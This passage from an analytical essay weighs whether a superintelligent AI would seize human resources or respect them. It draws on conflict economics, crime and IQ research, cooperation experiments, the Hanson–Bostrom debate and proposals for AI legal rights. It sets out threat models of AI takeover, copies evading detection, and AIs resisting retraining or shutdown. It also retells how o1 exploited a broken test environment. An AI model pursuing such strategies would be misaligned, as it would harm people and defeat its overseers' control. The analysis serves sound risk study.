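On this model, Joe might be a bigger threat to a productive machine than it is to him. But the formulas hold only when the differences between them are fairly modest, and a superintelligence would probably be better at making weapons as well as goods. If it were a thousand times better at both, Joe's best choice would be to put everything he had into weapons, and he would still have only about a 3% chance of winning. Raising *m*, which measures how decisive conflict is, to 2 would cut that to about 0.6%. Hirshleifer likewise found that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive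 enough.

Goldstein argued that both sides can usually do better with a deal than a war, so having the stronger army is not in itself a reason to use it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas explained that the two sides might fight anyway because nobody can enforce a long-term promise to disarm. A settlement therefore leaves both paying for weapons year after year, while a war that removes the opponent for good would end that expense.

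In a model with two evenly matched sides and two periods, if *m* is 1 and both sides care about the two periods equally, they prefer war whenever it would destroy less than 20% of what they are fighting over. If they care only half as much about the second period, the limit falls to about 14%. So patience, effective weapons and little destruction favour war. A superintelligence might well be patient, have effective weapons and be able to limit the destruction.

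A rough version of the same comparison is enough for a machine much stronger than people. Suppose that to live alongside people it must devote 3% of its output every year to defences, and that it gains almost nothing from trading with them. It would gain from a quick war that permanently reduced its output by 2%, but not from one that reduced it by 5%. As the machine's lead grew, it would need fewer defences, so it would have less to gain by getting rid of people. But a war would also do it less damage. Eventually its choice would probably depend on the value of the land and energy that people use.

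Trade could also stop without a war. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) describes a model in which a small country gains relatively more from trade than a large one and spends more than expected on weapons. If the large country is big enough and expects a conflict later, it stops trading altogether. The gains in Hall's swap are similarly unequal, since the machine saves 1.8 seconds and Joe saves four hours, which he could spend building weapons. A machine that was even slightly worried about Joe might refuse the swap, since it would lose only 1.8 seconds.

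The absence of law does not always lead to fighting. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that even parties who meet only once may cooperate, although one may dominate the other. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, found that such an arrangement lasts only if extra effort put into fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above what they need to survive. Powerful machines could break the first condition with more decisive weapons and the second by pushing human incomes below subsistence.

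### Reasons to leave people their property

Optimists have several reasons to think that seizure would cost a machine more than these calculations suggest.

Conflict destroys a great deal. Skaperdas and Vaidya cited a study of 115 conflicts in which the affected economies lost an average of 13% of GDP over ten years, and about 20% in civil wars. Even organised crime can be very expensive. After mafia activity suddenly increased in two regions of southern Italy, GDP per person was 16% lower than it would otherwise have been.

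These are large losses, but a machine that wanted Joe's land for solar panels would lose nothing when his workshop burned down.

The local knowledge that Forste valued and the institutions that Hall valued would similarly give the machine more to lose by seizing Joe's land. If Joe knew things worth 50 widgets a day to the machine, it would gain from seizure only if his land added more than 54 a day, after subtracting the widgets spent on guarding it. That protects him as long as he keeps learning things that the machine can't find out using fewer resources, but knowledge that he can explain once and for all stops protecting him when he has explained it.

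The argument from investment is stronger. People who expect to lose whatever they make have little reason to make it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) applies this to a machine that is greedy, stronger than people and indifferent to their welfare. If people can move between rival machines, they will leave one that takes too much, and it will lose its income. Each machine therefore takes only some of what they make. If people cannot leave, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, which makes stealing from them unprofitable. A patient machine then pays in advance for goods it would otherwise steal.

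Suppose people produce 100 a year if they can keep 40, but only the 20 they need to survive if they expect to lose the rest. A machine that takes 80 in the first year gets nothing after that. One that takes 60 every year has taken more by the end of the second year. The machine is still stealing from people, but they survive, and it has a selfish reason to limit what it takes.

However, this holds only if the machine wants what people produce. If their land would yield 70 a year without them, the machine does better to remove them than to take its 60. The comparison with predators and prey has the same weakness, because a predator that wipes out its prey loses its food. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that invasive species are a better comparison, since companies design AI to do what people already do. An invasive species competes with native species for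 the same living space and can do well without them.

A machine might also pay people to remain peaceful. Skaperdas and Vaidya described models in which property owners do better by subsidising workers' wages, or even giving workers land, than by leaving them with a reason to steal. A machine that controlled most of the economy might support people for the same reason, but only while they could still cause it trouble.

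Barnett made a more general objection in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. People would fight very hard against a machine that tried to kill them for their atoms. The machine would also have to overcome the laws and norms that protect them, and it would gain a reputation for preying on others. He thought these drawbacks could easily outweigh the value of the atoms. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to develop technology that made killing people take fewer resources than trading with them, at a time when no other AI was both worth trading with and concerned about humans. Barnett's objection depends heavily on who would still be able to resist the machine or hold its conduct against it.

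### A little sunlight

The remaining reply is that a superintelligence would not need Earth. The solar system contains vastly more energy and material than people use, so a machine could lose little by leaving them alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also mentions that advanced AI could largely end scarcity as a source of conflict.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay against this view. He imagined superintelligences surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. They would have to give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth, about $170 billion at the time, is $77. Arnault wouldn't necessarily give you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

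Yudkowsky compared trying to buy Earth's sunlight from the machines to trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would get $77 worth of enjoyment from the cookie, he could buy one for less elsewhere. To buy the sunlight, people would have to use it to make something the machines valued more than anything the machines could make with it themselves. Yudkowsky thought it would be rather odd if people could do that.

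Some readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One estimated his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Yudkowsky answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen. Arnault can afford to give you money, but he still has to want to give it to you in particular.

The argument also assumes that at least some of the machines would want all the sunlight they could get. Yudkowsky thought companies would end up building such machines because relentless ones solve harder problems and earn more money. His example was OpenAI's o1 model. In a hacking test, the computer it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test system's setup, used it to start a new copy of the target, and had the copy print the secret it was looking for.

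This is evidence of persistence, but someone had given o1 the task, and the task ended when o1 found the secret. A machine could work just as hard at curing a disease without wanting the Sun's energy afterwards. Yudkowsky argues more convincingly that a machine probably has many wants, and that a single open-ended one would be enough to make it want more energy. Even a lazy machine might build a more ambitious one to do its work for it.

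Also, the machines would give up very little by sparing Earth only if they already controlled the rest of the Sun's output. At first, their factories, power stations and raw materials would all be on Earth, and leaving the planet to people could mean losing almost all of them. The machines would probably also need people most at that stage, so they might have good reasons to trade until they could build what they needed elsewhere.

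If the machines did surround the Sun, what people could sell would probably matter very little. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body runs on 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A machine with even a slight wish to keep people alive could spare that much power. But the wish would have to be strong enough for the machine to also leave them somewhere to live, which would mean giving up other uses of the planet.

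## What human evidence shows about intelligence, crime and power

Nobody can test in advance how a superintelligence would treat people, but researchers have studied how intelligence and power over others affect human behaviour. Hall found the evidence on intelligence encouraging, and wrote that criminality is "strongly and negatively correlated with IQ in humans".

IQ is a score on a set of reasoning tests. Test designers scale it so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

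### How strong the link is

Criminologists have changed their minds more than once about whether intelligence is linked to crime. Wright's encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* describes fifty studies from 1910 to 1914, which on average classed 51% of delinquents in institutions as "feebleminded". In 1931 the criminologist Edwin Sutherland found that adult offenders scored about the same as army draftees on intelligence tests, and most of the field lost interest in intelligence for the next four decades.

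Hirschi and Hindelang (1977) revived the subject with a review of earlier research. They concluded that IQ was related to officially recorded delinquency at least as strongly as social class or race was, and more strongly than either to the offences that young people themselves admitted. Later studies mostly agree that the link exists. Wright gives these figures:

| Sample | Measure of crime | Correlation with IQ |
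|---|---|---|
| 4,552 Danish men | Police records up to age 20 | −0.19 |
| 430 boys in Pittsburgh | Self-reported delinquency | −0.22 |
| 122 Swedish males | Registered offences up to age 30 | −0.25 (IQ at age three) |
| 257 students in San Diego | Self-reported serious offences | −0.16 |
| The same students | Self-reported minor offences | −0.08 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that IQ predicted offending perfectly, and 0 would mean that it did not help at all. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in offending that IQ accounts for, which is 4% at a typical correlation of −0.20. If half of a population had a high IQ and half of the population offended, a correlation of −0.20 would mean that 60% of the low-IQ half offended, compared with 40% of the high-IQ half.

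Wright considered this moderately strong. In one study of young people, the correlation with crime was 0.40 for having delinquent friends and −0.13 for having a full-time job.

The differences look much larger when researchers compare the two ends of the IQ range. One study in Hirschi and Hindelang's review followed 411 London boys for ten years. Davis reports in *The Relationship Between Delinquency and IQ* that one in five of those with an IQ of 90 or less became repeat offenders, compared with one in fifty of those at 110 or more. In *Initiation into crime*, Galloway and Pudney (2011) studied Norwegian men born between 1977 and 1981, nearly all of whom had taken an army ability test. At the age of greatest risk, men in the lowest ability group were 6 to 17 times as likely to receive a first criminal charge as men in the highest. The gap was widest for theft and violence and narrowest for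 alcohol and drug offences.

Even so, four out of five of the low-scoring London boys did not become repeat offenders. Hall was right about the direction of the link, but "strongly" exaggerates it if it means that IQ is a good guide to who will commit crimes.

### Whether it is a straight line

The human evidence most relevant to superintelligent machines is from the top of the IQ range. It would be more reassuring if crime kept falling there as IQ rose than if it levelled off.

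Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, compared intelligence scores with nine measures of offending from official records for Finnish men born in 1987. The data covered more than 20,000 men and their records from age 15 to 21, according to Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*. Offending mostly fell in a straight line as scores rose, with some signs of a curve at both ends. Men with the lowest scores often offended slightly less than those just above them, and among men with the highest scores, the decline seemed to stop or even slightly reverse.

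Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, found a more pronounced curve in a survey of young Americans, in which those with low or high IQs offended less than those in between. They warned that IQ is so closely tied to social and economic status that statistical methods may be unable to separate the two.

Neither study says much about crimes that require a senior job. Hardly anyone controls a company's accounts at the age of 21.

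### Why abler people have fewer convictions

Schooling is probably the best-supported explanation for the link between IQ and delinquency. Hirschi and Hindelang argued that IQ affects delinquency through a series of school variables. In Hirschi's earlier survey of 4,077 California students, 49% of the boys who disliked school had committed two or more delinquent acts, compared with 9% of those who liked it. In his account, boys who do badly at school come to dislike it, stop caring what their teachers think, and then feel free to break the rules.

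Another explanation is that children learn how to behave largely through language. The Pittsburgh study fits this well. Delinquency correlated at −0.33 with verbal ability, but only −0.06 with performance on non-verbal tasks such as visual puzzles.

Self-control may also matter. *Executive Functioning and Offending Behavior* (Griffith, Nowalis and Monroe-Gulick, 2024) combined 37 studies of executive functioning, the mental skills people use to plan and hold back impulses. People who had been in trouble with the law scored about half a standard deviation lower than those who had not, though the gap varied widely between studies.

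Poverty could also explain the link, by both lowering test scores and raising crime, in which case intelligence may not be the cause. Lynam and colleagues (1993), in *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency*, found that the link remained after they controlled for race, class and how hard the Pittsburgh boys tried on the test. Controlling for a detailed family history only slightly reduced the link in Norway. However, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), who studied convictions for violence among 700,514 Swedish men, cautioned that social and economic differences are very hard to measure, so controlling for them may not remove all of their influence.

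A New Zealand study by Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva found no significant difference in IQ between offenders the police had caught and offenders unknown to the police. Both groups scored lower than young people who had not offended. This suggests that the link between low IQ and crime does not exist only because more intelligent offenders escape arrest more often. But Wright noted that IQ correlates more strongly with official records than with self-reported crime, so detection may explain part of the link.

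Galloway and Pudney showed that lower intelligence could be linked to crime even without any defect of character or judgement. In their model, teenagers decide whether to commit crimes, knowing that a criminal record would reduce their later earnings. Abler teenagers expect to earn more, so they have more to lose.

Suppose a theft is worth 5 and the chance of getting caught is 20%. A criminal record would cost a less able teenager 20 in future earnings and a more able one 100. Their expected losses are 4 and 20, so only the less able teenager steals. Now suppose the more able teenager is also better at avoiding the police and has only a 4% chance of getting caught. That teenager's expected loss falls from 20 to 4, so both teenagers steal.

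Skill at avoiding arrest therefore hides some crimes by able people, making them look more law-abiding in police records than they are, and also gives them less reason to obey the law. For most people, the gain in lawful earnings seems to have been the stronger influence, at least on the crimes that Galloway and Pudney counted, which excluded economic offences because there were too few to analyse in detail.

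### High-IQ offenders and white-collar crime

In *Criminal Genius*, Oleson (2016) studied people with very high IQs, who are missing from most of this research. He asked 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7, and a control group of 756 with an average of 115.4, whether they had committed any of 72 offences, ranging from abusing privileges at work to homicide. To his surprise, the high-IQ group reported more offending.

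White-collar crime rose with IQ. The questionnaire asked about forging signatures, misreporting taxes, manipulating accounts, trading on privileged information, hacking, and copying copyrighted material, which many people would hardly consider a crime. A little over half of the respondents with IQs around 100 reported at least one of these white-collar offences. The share rose by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points of IQ on Oleson's trend line.

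Marvelli (2017), reviewing *Criminal Genius*, reported that the high-IQ offenders were also arrested, prosecuted and sentenced at a lower rate. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, an article based on the same survey, covered eight violent offences, including robbery, serious assault and homicide. The high-IQ group reported more arrests for these than the control group did, but fewer convictions.

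The survey's sample is a serious weakness. Oleson recruited the high-IQ group from a society for people with very high IQs, from elite universities and from prisons. Including prisoners would tend to raise the amount of crime he found. He surveyed the high-IQ and control groups seven years apart and had to estimate some people's IQs from their education or occupation. Marvelli pointed out that the control group was well above average in intelligence, so the survey cannot show that very intelligent people offend more than ordinary people. It is better evidence that a high IQ does not stop people from committing crimes, especially ones that attract little attention.

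Davis describes a study of 256 young men in Ohio and Idaho who had been on probation. Those with higher IQs had committed more property crime, while the most violent group had below-average scores. The researcher suggested that crimes requiring foresight may suit more intelligent offenders.

The damage a criminal can do depends on position as well as ability. A shop assistant can steal what is in the till, but a finance director can move millions, and the people most likely to notice may be the director's own staff. Intelligence helps people get such jobs, so although it keeps them out of burglary, it can give them the opportunity to commit much larger crimes. The number of offenders is therefore a poor measure of harm, because one large fraud can do more damage than thousands of thefts.

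### What intelligent people do in repeated games

In crime statistics, the effects of intelligence are mixed with those of schooling, income and opportunity. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same choices. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) describes experiments that did this with 792 university students. In the main sessions, the researchers used a test of visual reasoning to divide the students into higher- and lower-scoring groups. The students did not know how the researchers had chosen the groups, and each played only with others in the same group.

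The main game was a *prisoner's dilemma*, which Axelrod had used in his tournaments. Two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who cheated got 25 each. If only one cheated, the cheat got 50 and the other got 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. When a match ended, everyone moved to a new partner.

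Proto and colleagues found that the two groups began in much the same way and then grew apart. By the end, the higher-scoring group cooperated 80–90% of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40%. Results in the other games were more mixed:

| Game | Gain from breaking a good arrangement | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of another round | 2 points | Large |
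| Prisoner's dilemma, 50% chance of another round | 2 points | Small, except in one session |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 4 points | Higher scorers compromised more |
| Battle of the sexes | None | Higher scorers slightly faster to take turns |
| Stag hunt | None | None |

In the *battle of the sexes*, both players want to coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome, so the fair solution is to take turns. One version adds a compromise that gives both players 48 points every round. In the *stag hunt*, both players do best if they both choose the stag, but a player who chooses it alone gets nothing.

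Intelligence mattered most when players had to give up a small immediate gain to protect a larger one later. Much of the difference came from lapses by lower-scoring players, who were more likely to cheat a partner straight after both had cooperated, even though this usually ended the cooperation. The higher-scoring players do not seem to have been nicer. Both groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt good, and the higher scorers were if anything more likely to retaliate after a partner cheated.

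With a 50% chance of another round, cooperation was low in both groups apart from one session. A simple calculation helps to explain why. Suppose every player either always cheats or cooperates until the partner cheats. With a 75% chance of another round, cooperating earns an average of 192 points against a cooperator and 87 against a cheat, while cheating earns 125 and 100. Cooperating is therefore better if at least 16% of partners cooperate. When the chance of another round falls to 50%, the figure rises to 38%, so an intelligent player has good reason to be more suspicious when the relationship will probably be short.

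Results from the sessions that mixed higher and lower scorers give Hall some support. Cooperation rose among both, and players earned about 3 points a round more than players of the same ability in low-scoring groups. Earnings became more equal over time, so the more intelligent players do not seem to have taken advantage of the others.

But unlike a superintelligence, those players did not know who was less intelligent. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 430 people in Germany (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, 2024). About half could see their own intelligence score and their partner's approximate score.

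Higher scorers became less cooperative when they knew that their partner had scored lower. In the prisoner's dilemma, they were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the first round, and Lambrecht and colleagues found that the effect grew with the difference in scores. The lower-scoring partners adjusted less and lost about 2.3 points per opening round. In the battle of the sexes, higher scorers insisted on their preferred outcome more often. They did not get it more often, but their partners got their own preferred outcome less often.

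This was mostly distrust of the partner's competence. When the payoffs in the battle of the sexes became more unequal, so that players lost more by giving way, the higher scorers stopped pushing. Lambrecht and colleagues suspected that the higher scorers expected more resistance. The weaker players had some protection because they could still refuse to go along.

### What people do when nobody can punish them

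Economists use two simple games to measure how much that protection is worth. In both, one player decides how to divide some money with a stranger. In the *ultimatum game*, the stranger can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the *dictator game*, the stranger has to accept.

A 2004 review by the economists Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that people offered about 40% of the money on average in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. In dictator games, where the recipient can't refuse, Christoph Engel's 2011 review found that people gave about 28% on average, and more than a third gave nothing. The weaker party's share is therefore roughly a third smaller when it can't say no.

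Punishment also helps groups cooperate. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2000 that people contributed much more to a shared fund when they could pay to fine members who gave little. In a 2015 experiment by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, some participants became leaders who decided how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

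These laboratory experiments involve small sums, and they do not show that power corrupts everyone. The average dictator still gives more than a quarter of the money to a stranger who can do nothing in return. People evidently have some reason other than fear to be generous, though part of the reason may be that experimenters are watching.

### Pinker and the decline of violence

The psychologist Steven Pinker made a historical version of the optimistic argument in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. He argued that violence has declined over the centuries. European homicide rates, for example, fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century. He attributed the decline partly to an "escalator of reason", in which people became better at abstract thinking and so found it easier to see things from other people's point of view and harder to justify treating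 their own interests as special. He connected this with the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century.

Critics have questioned both the decline and the explanation. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued that the largest wars are so rare that several decades without one are not evidence of a trend. The philosopher John Gray objected that Enlightenment ideas, which Pinker credits with making people more humane, also inspired revolutionary terror.

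The effect of reasoning is also hard to isolate, because Pinker gives much of the credit to governments that punish violence and to trade, which makes other people more valuable alive. In Norway, according to Galloway and Pudney, test scores rose from the 1950s to the mid-1990s, but criminal charges increased substantially from the late 1980s. The share of men charged between the ages of 15 and 23 was 22.0% for those born in 1977 and 25.1% for those born in 1981. Changes in policing may account for some of this increase, but rising scores were not enough to bring recorded crime down.

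### From people to machines

Even if more intelligent people commit less crime, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would commit hardly any. One participant in an online discussion of this idea compared that inference to a mistake about rockets. Big space rockets explode less often than the small ones built by new companies, and the very small ones that armies use explode all the time, but this doesn't mean that a rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V must be safe.

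Another participant attributed the pattern in rockets to money. Explosions are more expensive when rockets are bigger, so builders spend more on testing them, but nobody tests intelligent people's brains more thoroughly than other people's. This participant argued that if intelligence and goals are independent in machines, someone should explain why they appear to be connected in humans.

According to research on crime, more intelligent people tend to do better at school, get better jobs and lose more if they are convicted. These differences depend on their place in society as well as their minds, so they would apply to a machine only if it had a similar place, with earnings of its own that it would lose if convicted.

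The IQ scale is also a poor guide to anything beyond the human range. It ranks people against each other, and only about one person in eight billion would be expected to score above 195. Extending the trend lines past that point gives conflicting predictions, neither of which deserves much confidence. The Finnish line suggests that a sufficiently intelligent man would commit no crimes, while Oleson's line reaches 100% for white-collar crime at an IQ of about 260.

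The bigger problem is that every person in these studies, whatever their IQ, had several things in common that a machine may lack.

Humans have social emotions, such as sympathy, guilt and shame, which evolved in animals that lived in groups. In the study by Proto and colleagues, students with high and low intelligence scores were about equally likely to say they cooperated because it felt good or right. Greater intelligence seems to have made students more reliable at pursuing an aim that both groups already shared. It might also make a machine more reliable at pursuing a different aim. The average gift of 28% in dictator games also came from people with human feelings, and a machine without any substitute for those feelings might give nothing.

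People are also similar in strength. Even the most brilliant person has to sleep, cannot be in two places at once and would lose a fight against a few ordinary people. In the German experiment, an even smaller gap, a few extra correct answers on a test, was enough to reduce cooperation.

Finally, nearly everyone can be punished. Even dictators depend on guards and officials who may turn against them. Suppose one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could not punish the other and had to cooperate in every round. The other player could then cheat every time and earn an average of 200 points per match, compared with 192 for cooperating. The cheater would gain only 8 points, but the partner's earnings would fall from 192 to 48. If the stronger player cared only about points, greater intelligence would just help it notice sooner that cheating earns more.

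## Whether law and rival machines could deter a superintelligence

In 1996 Hanson thought that police, armies and other machines could punish a superintelligence, while Bostrom thought it might escape them all.

### The exchange between Hanson and Bostrom

Hanson opened on 26 August by arguing that institutions and mutual dependence, more than affection, protect short people from tall ones and could protect people from AIs. But he was writing about AIs "who are not enslaved" and who have a place in human institutions, own property, and have alliances with different nations and corporations. Property would give an AI something to lose, and having different allies would make it less likely that all the AIs united against people.

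On 30 August Bostrom asked whether this meant that a somewhat malicious AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal and the police would come for it. Hanson confirmed that it did, and said that in the worst case people would hunt the AI down and kill it. If that did not deter it enough, they might also kill "all its kin", which he called an ancient idea.

Bostrom returned to the subject of the police on 3 September. He thought people could handle a moderately capable machine. If it misbehaved in a laboratory, someone would switch it off. If it ran a banking system, the losses could be large, but it would hardly threaten total destruction unless someone gave it control of the US nuclear arsenal.

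A machine a million times faster than a human brain might give the police nothing to investigate, because people would do most of the damage themselves and the machine would look innocent. Bostrom described society as a system in which small disturbances often have large effects. How much manipulation the machine needed would depend on how close society already was to a disaster, such as a medical experiment that accidentally produces a deadly virus, or a small incident that leads to escalating hatred between China and the United States.

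The same day, Hanson granted that people would be at the mercy of a single hostile AI far ahead of everyone else, but added that they could fear the same from one person who controlled any vastly superior technology, such as nanotechnology or nuclear weapons. He expected AIs to be close enough in ability to "police each other".

Bostrom answered on 4 September with a fast scenario and a slow one. In the fast one, an AI keeps improving its own design, as in the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. If nanotechnology were as powerful as some people expected, access to one laboratory might be enough for the AI to win before anyone else knew there was a contest.

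In the slow scenario, the first AI's discoveries spread and people use them to build other AIs. Bostrom doubted that these later AIs would protect anyone, because they would be the first AI's offspring and might inherit its values. They could then form a "tacit consensus" in favour of getting rid of people. The same could happen if the bad values came from the first AI's makers or from moral convergence.

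The fast scenario depends on how quickly machines improve compared with how long their rivals take to catch up. If abilities double every year, a machine with a three-month lead is about 19% more able than its nearest rival, and several rivals together could probably restrain it. If abilities double every week, the same lead makes it about 8,000 times as able. Hanson's expectation is most likely to hold if progress is slow or discoveries leak quickly.

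The slow scenario is harder for Hanson to answer because it does not require any machine to be more capable than the others. Machines of equal ability can police each other only if some of them object to the crime.

### Why threats might fail

Sandberg replied to More's extortion scenario that any superintelligence could deduce that humans react irrationally to extortion. This suggests that the prospect of such a reaction could deter a superintelligence even without police. Sandberg did not expect a conflict like the one in *The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which a defence computer takes control by threatening people with nuclear missiles.

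An extortionist profits only if enough victims pay. Suppose a machine demands 100 from each victim. When a victim refuses, the machine loses 200, because carrying out the threat uses up resources and the victim takes revenge. If nine victims in ten pay, the machine gains 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70 per victim on average. If only half pay, it loses 50 per victim. It needs more than two-thirds of them to pay to make a profit.

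Victims who cared only about their losses would give in whenever the demand was smaller than the threatened harm. Angry victims may refuse anyway, and may want to hurt the machine so much that they shut down a network they rely on. A machine that could predict this would make fewer threats than one that expected victims to care only about their losses.

The protection is fairly narrow, though. The machine might also be able to predict which people would pay, and threaten only those. Anger does little to prevent crimes that do not require the victim's agreement, such as emptying a bank account. If a machine already planned to take something from people, expecting them to fight back irrationally could be a reason to disable them without warning.

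### What deterrence requires

In Becker's model, deterrence works through the chance of capture, *p*, and the penalty, *F*. For a machine to face a serious risk of punishment, several things have to be true:

- someone notices the crime
- someone traces it to the right machine
- someone is able to punish that machine
- the machine has something to lose

Suppose a hundred copies of a machine each commit one fraud, and each fraud has an independent 5% chance of coming to light. The police would almost certainly notice at least one (the chance is 99.4%), but on average 95 would stay hidden. If the proceeds put the machine beyond anyone's reach, the police could not punish it when they found out. Rival machines could help, because they could watch the copies as fast as the copies act.

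The police may find it difficult to trace a crime to a particular copy of an AI because identical copies leave similar evidence. They might learn which model committed a fraud but not which copy. If they punished one of ten suspects at random, the guilty copy's risk of punishment would fall to a tenth, and the penalty would have to be ten times as large to deter it equally well.

The police can stop a human criminal by arresting one person. To stop a machine for good, they may need to find every copy, including any backups in other countries, because any copy they miss could make more. If there are a hundred copies and the police have a 99% chance of finding each one, they have only about a 37% chance of finding them all.

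The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Suppose a copy's lifetime of work would advance its goal by 3,000 units, but the other copies could replace it by giving up 20 units. If all the copies care only about the shared goal, deleting a guilty one sets them back 20 units, not 3,000. Arrests would therefore do little to deter a group of such copies. Copies that cared about their own survival would be easier to deter.

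Hanson's suggestion of killing the machine's kin would make the penalty heavy again and give the copies a reason to stop each other from offending. But it works only if the police can find nearly all the copies, and it could backfire, because once one copy had committed a crime, the others would expect to die for it and would have nothing to lose by joining in. If the copies were separate agents with different aims, killing them all would also punish the innocent.

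Taking away property is a more promising penalty, because a machine cannot replace a confiscated data centre or a closed bank account by copying itself. A machine that needed these for its goal would lose something no matter how many copies it had. This penalty requires AIs to own property, as they do in Hanson's scenario, and other people to be able to find and seize it.

### Why the tall do not enslave the short

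In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) took a position much closer to Hanson's than he had in his emails. The question was whether superintelligent machines or *posthumans*, beings whose abilities radically exceed those of present humans, would threaten ordinary people. He wrote that human society is always at risk from some group deciding that another is fit for slavery or slaughter. He added that modern societies have laws and institutions to prevent this, and that these work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence.

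His example was that the tallest 90% of the population could in principle unite to kill or enslave the shortest 10%. They do not, which he took as evidence that a well-organised society can hold together even when it contains many groups that could destroy the rest if they united.

One reason they do not is that height is a poor basis for an alliance. Tall people have short friends and short children. They also have no reason to think the killing would stop after one round. Each round would leave a new shortest tenth, and after seven rounds less than half the original population would be left. Most people therefore have a selfish reason to defend a rule that protects the shortest.

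This argument works fairly well for people who improve themselves gradually. Bostrom expected enhanced people to form a continuum that overlapped with unenhanced people, with no obvious place to draw a line. The line between machines and humans could be much clearer. A machine has no human children, and it knows that it will never be human itself. Slave owners in the Americas were in a similar position, because they drew the line by race and did not expect to be enslaved themselves.

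Bostrom made an exception for a being so capable that it alone, or a small group of its kind, could take over the planet. Such a being would not need to persuade nine-tenths of the population to join it, so the comparison with tall people does not apply. For this machine, the one that matters most in the dispute, he relied on its motives and not on the law. He wrote that anyone building it must ensure that it had no psychopathic tendencies. It should have friendliness to humans as its top goal, and before running it, the builders should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than the alternatives.

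### Hanson's preference for law over values

Hanson continued to put law first. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he described asking students in a law and economics class what sort of robots they would like. Most wanted weak, vulnerable robots with lower status than people. At a workshop the same week, about two dozen experts were willing to accept very capable robots but mostly agreed that it was very important for the robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

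He asked the reader to imagine having to move to another country. People would want a place where they could earn a living, buy what they liked cheaply and not have to fear for their lives or property. Few would choose a country by how its citizens answer surveys about their values. Likewise, people should want robots that are capable and law-abiding. What the robots wanted would not matter much if they got it mainly through trade.

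Hanson thought that once robots were vastly more capable than people, people would be like retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. He thought people could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace with them under the same law they used among themselves. A robot that weakened that law would then weaken its own protection.

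But robots would lack the reasons locals have to protect retired people. Most locals have elderly relatives and expect to live off their own savings one day. Robots may respect each other's property out of self-interest and still treat human property differently.

In the comments, one reader asked why anyone who could build robots to obey the law would not also give them other good values. Another thought the main danger was that AIs would seize power, so the law would need effective ways to prevent power from being centralised. This reader thought that might work only if many AIs competed with each other.

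The choice between law and values is also less clear than Hanson's title suggests. If people cannot enforce the law against a machine, and no other machine will do it for them, the machine will obey only if it has some other motive, in which case respect for the law is one of its values.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Hanson's remark about AIs "who are not enslaved" has since become a detailed proposal. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued that governments should give sufficiently capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights. Their aim is to protect people, so the argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or can suffer.

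Salib and Goldstein started from current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If 40% of an AI's goals overlap with the company's, the company will want to replace it with one that has an 80% overlap. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the AI will have an incentive to resist. If it does, police and governments will probably side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disempower people in general.

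They modeled this as a prisoner's dilemma. For people, "attack" means switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means any strategy that would stop people from pursuing their goals. The numbers are illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

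Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to delete it if they can and has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

Salib and Goldstein also considered a simple right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Under it, people would still make the AI work for them but would treat it less badly. To keep the peace, they would have to give the AI more than the 1,000 it could get from a war and keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. This is possible with 5,000 to divide, but not with 3,999. People would also lose more by honouring a more generous right, so an AI would doubt that they would honour it for long.

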